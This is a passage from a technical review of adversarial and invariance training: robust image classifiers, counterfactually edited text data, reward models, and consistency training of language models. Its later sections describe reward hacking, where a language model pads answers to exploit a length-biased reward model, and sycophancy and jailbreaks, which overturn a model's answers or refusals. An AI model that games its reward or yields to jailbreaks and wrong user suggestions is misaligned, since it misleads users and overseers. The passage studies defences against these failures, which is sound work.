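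A calculation for a single linear layer, which isn't in the paper, suggests why. Let z = Wx, let g = z′ − z be the shift that the attack causes, and let the penalty be half the squared distance. A training step of size η on each part changes the clean representation by

$$-\eta\,(x'\cdot x)\,g\quad\text{(part with sg}(z)\text{)},\qquad +\eta\,(x\cdot x)\,g\quad\text{(part with sg}(z')\text{)}.$$

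The same weights process both images, so neither part of the penalty can move one representation without moving the other. The part with sg(z) pushes both representations against the attack, as training on perturbed images also tends to do, while the part with sg(z′) pushes both in the attack's direction. Because x′ is almost the same as x, the two pushes nearly cancel, and the full penalty mostly makes the layer less sensitive to the perturbation.

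In this simple case, the stop-gradient makes the penalty act more like extra adversarial training and less like invariance regularization. This fits Waseda and colleagues' finding that clean and perturbed representations grew further apart when they used the stop-gradient.

### Shared normalisation

The other problem comes from batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each internal feature using its average and spread over a batch of images. During training, it also stores running estimates of these statistics to use after training. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so estimates from a mixture of the two suit neither.

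Waseda and colleagues trained a network with separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, sharing all the other weights. After training, they used the layers for perturbed images on every image, so they didn't need to know which images were clean. The choice of normalisation layers alone determined whether the network was robust. Switching to the layers for clean images raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 92.8% but lowered accuracy against 20 steps of PGD from 52.1% to 2.0%.

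The next table shows how much each remedy helps on CIFAR-10. The pairs again give clean and then robust accuracy.

| Version of the penalty | 18-layer network | 34-layer wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9%, 46.5% | 86.3%, 41.2% |
| Stop-gradient | 82.5%, 45.2% | 86.6%, 42.0% |
| Separate normalisation | 84.4%, 48.0% | 87.1%, 47.3% |
| Both | 85.5%, 49.3% | 88.3%, 48.0% |

The stop-gradient alone made the smaller network slightly worse. In the larger network, separate normalisation accounted for six of the nearly seven points gained in robust accuracy. Much of the original penalty's poor performance thus came from a technical fault unrelated to which features are irrelevant.

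The full method, AR-AT, also adds a small network that predicts z from z′, and applies the penalty to the prediction error. This relaxes invariance further, because the two representations can differ as long as z is predictable from z′. Adding the network raised clean accuracy by roughly one or two points and left robust accuracy about the same.

### How much of the gain is real?

In the 34-layer network, AR-AT had 90.9% clean accuracy and 50.8% robust accuracy, compared with 84.3% and 51.8% for TRADES. Waseda and colleagues rank methods by the sum of the two accuracies, which weights them equally. But a developer can raise clean accuracy with any adversarial training method by using smaller perturbations. A fairer test would compare the clean accuracy of AR-AT and another method at the same robust accuracy.

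Their appendix allows this comparison by varying the perturbation bound used in training for AR-AT and for TRADES with AWP, a technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training. All the tests use a bound of 8/255.

| Method | Training bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES with AWP | 4/255 | 89.4% | 50.7% |
| TRADES with AWP | 5/255 | 87.8% | 52.6% |
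| TRADES with AWP | 6/255 | 86.8% | 53.9% |
| TRADES with AWP | 8/255 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.8% | 51.2% |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.8% | 52.6% |

When AR-AT and TRADES are both trained with perturbations of 8/255, AR-AT's clean accuracy is almost six points higher, but its robust accuracy is four points lower. At the same robust accuracy, 52.6%, AR-AT's clean accuracy is two points higher. So about a third of the six-point difference is a real improvement, and training TRADES with smaller perturbations could provide the rest.

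The remedies look better when applied to TRADES itself. In the 18-layer network, a modified version with a stop-gradient and separate normalisation raised clean accuracy from 81.3% to 85.6%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 48.5%. This version also trains on the correct labels of perturbed images, which plain TRADES does not, so the two remedies may not account for the whole gain.

Greater invariance is unlikely to have produced these gains. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed representations, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It was 0.999 for the original penalty, 0.969 for TRADES, 0.945 for AR-AT and 0.942 for standard adversarial training. AR-AT's invariance, which they describe as high, was almost the same as that of standard adversarial training, and the most invariant network was among the less accurate ones.

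### Should the representation stay the same at all?

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that adversarial training already imposes too much invariance on difficult images. When they attacked an adversarially trained network, its class scores changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that the network has learned to ignore the perturbation on the images where the attack succeeds, and that the attack succeeds because the decision boundary lies too close to those images.

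At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The count of successful attacks includes every wrong answer on a perturbed image, even when the network was already wrong about the clean image. A typical network of this type gets 83% of clean images right and 52% of attacked ones, so about a third of the "successes" required no change in the answer. Images near the decision boundary also need only a small change in the scores to be misclassified. Easy targets like these would therefore produce small score changes, which don't show that the network has learned these images too well.

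Wang and colleagues develop the idea further in "Robust Alignment". They want a representation h to change in proportion to the perturbation Δ:

$$h(x+\mu\Delta)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big)\quad\text{for }0\le\mu\le1.$$

The condition rules out abrupt or uneven changes in the representation. A representation that doesn't change at all still satisfies the equation, since both sides are zero, even though they present the condition as an alternative to invariance.

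Their practical method takes two augmented copies of an image, perturbs both, and blends them. It then penalises any difference between the network's output for the blend and the same blend of its outputs for the unperturbed copies. This still trains the network to ignore the perturbation in its output, so the method is closer to the usual penalties than you would expect from the argument.

When combined with smaller perturbations for images near the boundary, the method raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points over standard adversarial training for an 18-layer network. For a wider, 28-layer network, the gains were 0.05 and 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues also added it to ReBAT, a recent method that already includes weight averaging. This raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. Wang and Liu's method reached 82.3% and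 50.8% in the same comparison, about the same as ReBAT alone.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to match the internal features of two already trained teacher networks, one accurate on clean images and the other robust. Adding the accurate teacher raised clean accuracy from 83.3% with the robust teacher alone to 84.0%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 51.8%. When each version uses its best training settings, the difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 0.4 points, about one standard error on 10,000 test images.

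### Gains that depend on the attack

Many of these improvements are small enough that the choice of attack matters. A second version of Wang and colleagues' method, with a different loss, beat standard adversarial training by 3.1 points against ten steps of PGD but by only 0.8 against AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 3.2 points lower.

The discrepancy between PGD and AutoAttack results is even clearer for S2O, Jin and colleagues' penalty on correlated weights. At one strength, adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy against PGD from 52.8% to 54.2% but lowered accuracy against AutoAttack from 47.1% to 46.5%. A milder penalty improved both. With PGD results alone, the stronger penalty could have looked like an advance.

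Jin and colleagues also added S2O to AR-AT. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.8% to 53.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 90.5%. Weight averaging, which Waseda and colleagues had already tried with AR-AT, gave slightly higher robust accuracy (54.0%) and slightly lower clean accuracy (90.1%) than S2O.

### Current CIFAR-10 figures

The next table lists the main results in order of robust accuracy. The networks differ in size, so the table compares complete systems, not just training methods. All have 34 layers except the 28-layer and 70-layer networks.

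| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | None | 90.9% | 50.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| AR-AT with S2O | None | 90.5% | 53.2% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | None | 90.1% | 54.0% |
| CutMix, 28 layers | None | 86.2% | 57.5% |
| CutMix, 70 layers | None | 87.3% | 60.1% |
| Pang and colleagues' method with S2O, 28 layers | 1 million generated | 88.9% | 61.4% |
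| Random crops, 28 layers | 500,000 photographs | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| CutMix, 70 layers | 500,000 photographs | 92.2% | 66.6% |

Among the methods here that use no extra images, AR-AT has the highest clean accuracy and CutMix the highest robust accuracy. Either could be preferable, depending on how likely an attack is. The 70-layer network trained on outside photographs beats every version of AR-AT on both measures, by at least 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 12 in robust accuracy, but it is also much larger.

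Other models have reached higher robust accuracies than these. The best of the ten models that *Auto-ART* took from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, reached 70.7%, and the model in Bartoldson and colleagues' human study reached 74%.

Even with 500,000 extra photographs, the 70-layer network reached 92.2% clean accuracy, about four points below the 96.4% that Raghunathan and colleagues got from ordinary self-training with the same number of unlabelled images.

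## Does the approach carry over to text classifiers and reward models?

Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its verdict, while rewriting every sentence can leave the verdict unchanged. The number of changed letters or words is therefore a poor guide to whether the true label has changed, and text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 bound for images. Developers instead train classifiers on rewritten examples, so that the classifiers learn from the labels which changes matter.

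### Editing a review until its verdict changes

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit about 2,500 film reviews. Editors had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep it coherent, and change nothing unnecessary. One editor changed "thoroughly captivating" to "thoroughly mind numbing". Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

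Adding the edited reviews to the originals gives counterfactually augmented data. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 negative reviews and 40 positive ones. Editors leave the word unchanged because it describes the genre, not the critic's opinion. The edited copies add 100 positive and 40 negative reviews containing the word, so it appears in 140 of each and no longer predicts the label. This has the same effect as redrawing x₂ in the artificial task, but nobody has to list the irrelevant features. The edited copies also train the classifier to respond to changes that alter the label, as the human-labelled digits that had changed class did.

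The next table gives accuracy on the original test reviews, then on the edited ones. The linear classifier uses word frequencies, and BERT is a language model already trained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear classifier | Small recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 85.1%, 54.3% | 80.4%, 59.6% | 90.2%, 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edited copies | 83.7%, 87.3% | 81.5%, 92.0% | 88.5%, 95.1% |
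| 19,000 originals | 87.8%, 60.9% | 86.3%, 68.0% | 93.2%, 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited copies | 87.8%, 76.2% | 88.7%, 79.5% | 93.2%, 93.9% |

An edited review that still gets its old label is the text version of an invariance-based adversarial example. The linear classifier trained on 3,400 original reviews made this mistake on almost half of the edited reviews. Replacing half of its training data with edited copies raised its accuracy on edited reviews by 33 percentage points. On original reviews, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for the linear classifier and 1.7 for BERT, and raised it by 1.1 for the recurrent network. With 488 test reviews, all three differences are within sampling error.

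The linear classifier scored 76.2% on edited reviews when its training set included 19,000 originals, and 87.3% when every original had an edited copy. Words such as "horror" probably still predicted the label in the reviews without an edited copy, much as x₂ does when redrawing is incomplete.

The edited test reviews favour classifiers trained on edits from the same project, so reviews from other sources are a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Training with edited copies beat training on the same amount of original data in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

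### Features that editors leave alone

A feature that matters also stops predicting the label if editors never change it. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, illustrate this with natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first sentence describes two children eating pizza and the second says that two children are eating. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number looks irrelevant, and the classifier may later miss a contradiction caused by a wrong number.

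They also analyse a linear model in which some features matter and others only correlate with the label in training. Let m be the squared strength of the relevant features that editors change, where all the relevant features together have a squared strength of 1. If the misleading features are equally strong in training but useless at test time, the average squared difference from the ideal model's output is

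$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}\ \text{with the edited data},\qquad \frac16\ \text{without it}.$$

Augmentation therefore makes the model worse if m is below ½. These formulas come from working through the paper's printed assumptions. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, which doesn't seem to follow from those assumptions. With either threshold, editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than editing none.

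Their experiments show the same effect. They trained classifiers on 1,400 sentence pairs, half of them edited in one particular way. When the edits only inserted words, accuracy on other insertions was 79.3%, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary pairs. But accuracy on replaced words fell from 75.2% to 67.8%, and accuracy on added or removed negations fell from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on more types of edit, with the same number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

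Editors can also create new misleading clues. In the edited sentence pairs, words such as "not" coincided with contradiction even more often than in the originals. On pairs that contained a negation but weren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

The benefit of edited data for natural language inference is doubtful. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He found that edited data made little difference to BERT on a different dataset (60.2% against 59.7%) but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, from 73.8% to 70.0%. A stronger language model may already use many of the features that editors could change, so it may lose more accuracy when the edits cover only a few of them.

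More varied edits may help. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model make larger changes to film reviews, and in some settings these worked better than edits by people. It may also help to combine edits that keep the label, which reduce unwanted sensitivity, with edits that change it, which reduce unwanted invariance. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) either adds an irrelevant sentence to the evidence for a claim and keeps the label, or removes necessary evidence and changes the label to "not enough information".

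### Reward models and long answers

A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a language model's answer y to a prompt x. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which they know which one people preferred, usually by assuming that

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people usually preferred the longer answer, the reward model may learn to score length itself, and the language model can raise its score by padding its answers. Exploiting a flaw in the reward like this is called reward hacking.

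Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a reward model can be 80% accurate by always picking the longer answer. To counter this, they mix each prompt's own two answers with four answers to two other prompts. They label an answer to the right prompt as better than any answer to a different one, and label two answers to the wrong prompt as a tie.

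Six answers form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, eight have one on-topic answer, and six have none. Length doesn't predict the winner in the eight mixed pairs, because long answers are as likely to be off topic as short ones. If the longer answer wins 80% of original pairs, choosing the longer answer is right in only (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 53%, of the nine pairs that have a winner.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that corrects for length, up from 33.5%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which adds adversarial examples to the training data, also found the mixing method effective.

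The mixed data don't guarantee that training removes the effect of length and other artifacts on the preference, although Liu and colleagues claim it does. A reward model could prefer the on-topic answer and, if both are on topic, the longer one. This rule is right for all eight mixed pairs and 80% of the original ones, and it can still score two off-topic answers as a tie. The added pairs never penalise a preference for length when both answers are on topic, as they usually are when the reward model is in use.

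### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add pairs in which both answers are on topic. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify five qualities that matter, such as accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

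Other pairs teach the reward model what to ignore. Crome puts two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither one addresses the new question, so differences in length, tone or format shouldn't matter. As with the edited film reviews, nobody has to list these irrelevant features.

If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

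with Δ measured as winner minus loser in the first sum. (The paper prints the opposite sign before the second sum. This must be a misprint, because it would push tied scores apart.) The tie term is smallest when the scores are equal. It works like the uniform labels that Lee and colleagues gave to unrelated images, since a tie is the average of winning and losing.

The next table compares reward models that choose directly between two answers. The models are built on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, and trained on data from UltraFeedback. reWordBench alters the RewardBench examples in ways that should mostly preserve their meaning, such as paraphrases and typing errors.

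| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

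Srivastava and colleagues tested two types of reward model with each of three language models. Crome's RewardBench average was higher than RRM's in all six cases, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, mainly because it scored higher on safety and reasoning. It was less accurate than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Crome was also slightly less accurate on UltraFeedback, perhaps because it stopped using clues that help only in that dataset.

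Some of Crome's gain probably comes from the knowledge of the language model that rewrites the answers. The results in the table used Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Srivastava and colleagues used the open model Gemma 3 27B instead, Crome's advantage over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining advantage as evidence that the method itself helps. The ties seem to contribute, because every version with some kind of tie did better than the version with only rewritten answers.

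The practical benefit was smaller when the reward model was used to choose the best of several answers to harmful prompts. With 32 answers to choose from, attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome and 41.7% with RRM. Crome's rate was only 32.2% with two answers, so adding more answers made its choices less safe. This suggests that it still often scored harmful answers above refusals.

Crome also requires a lot of computation. The rewriting step produces about ten times as much data as the original 60,000 pairs. A filter then keeps the examples that are difficult for an ordinary reward model, which leaves a training set about 3.5 times the original size. The reward model also learns any mistakes the language model makes about which qualities matter.

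*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit the reward, and found severe failures on particular types of exploit. It proposes a repair that needs no retraining. Many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum w·h of internal features h. *HARVE* uses a small set of example pairs to find directions in h that are associated with exploits, and removes the part of w that lies along them. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new weights are

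$$w'=w-UU^\top w.$$

Changing h along those directions then has no effect on the score. This builds in the invariance, so it would also remove any real evidence of quality in those directions. *HARVE* reports that the edited reward models kept their general ability.

### Training a language model to ignore part of a prompt

A language model may answer a factual question correctly but change its answer when the user mentions preferring a wrong one, which is called sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the request comes with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the refusal. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as failures to ignore irrelevant text. Their training uses pairs of prompts, a clean one and a "wrapped" one with the irrelevant text added.

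The output-level version, BCT, records the model's own answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. The activation-level version, ACT, compares internal activations instead, much like the penalties on internal features in image networks. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{wrapped})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{clean})\big\|^2\Big],$$

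where h is the activation at layer l and position t, θ are the current parameters and θ₀ the original ones. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model's behaviour unstable.

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into a small model while it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the share of wrong suggestions the model resisted from 49% to 86%. Training the model to produce similar activations itself raised it to only 64%.

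For the next table, they trained separate versions of each model against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, used here without any added suggestions. The harmless requests in the last column resemble jailbreaks in style.

| Model | Training | Wrong suggestions resisted | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
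| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

The two versions worked about equally well against sycophancy on Gemma, and BCT worked slightly better on Gemini. BCT was much more effective against jailbreaks. In a smaller Gemma model trained against sycophancy, the distance between activations on clean and wrapped prompts grew during BCT. A language model can therefore give more consistent answers while its internal activations become less similar.

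Training a model on its own answers avoids teaching it an older model's mistakes. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini to be less sycophantic using answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak results were mixed, perhaps because the older models that supplied the answers in those experiments were almost as capable as the models being trained.

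### Does the model ignore the text or react to it differently?

Helpfulness fell most in the BCT version of Gemini, which answered 25 percentage points fewer of the harmless requests. The test had only 105 requests, but the drop is far too large to be chance. In discussing limitations, Irpan and colleagues describe the effect on instruction following as small, which is hard to reconcile with the 25-point drop. They expect adding harmless examples to the training data to solve the problem, and report that other settings did less damage but gave weaker protection.

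The choice of training examples may explain the drop. The training set included only cases where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, so the correct response to every wrapped prompt was a refusal. A model could satisfy BCT by learning to refuse whenever it sees such wrapping, but it would still be reacting to the irrelevant text. Training the model to answer wrapped harmless requests as well would break the link between wrapping and refusal.

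The sycophancy training has a similar weakness. The users in its examples always suggest a wrong answer, so a model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. Such a model would still pass the sycophancy test, which also uses only wrong suggestions. Adding correct suggestions to the test would show whether a model ignores the user's suggestions or avoids them.

The opposite risk is excessive invariance. For example, the right dose of a medicine may change if the user adds that the patient is a small child. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, but their tests don't measure this. The MMLU questions have no added text, and the harmless requests test only whether the model refuses, not whether it takes every detail into account.

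Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews do test for this kind of failure in text classifiers, because every edit changes the correct label. A similar test for language models would add one relevant sentence to each prompt and count how often the answer changes as it should.
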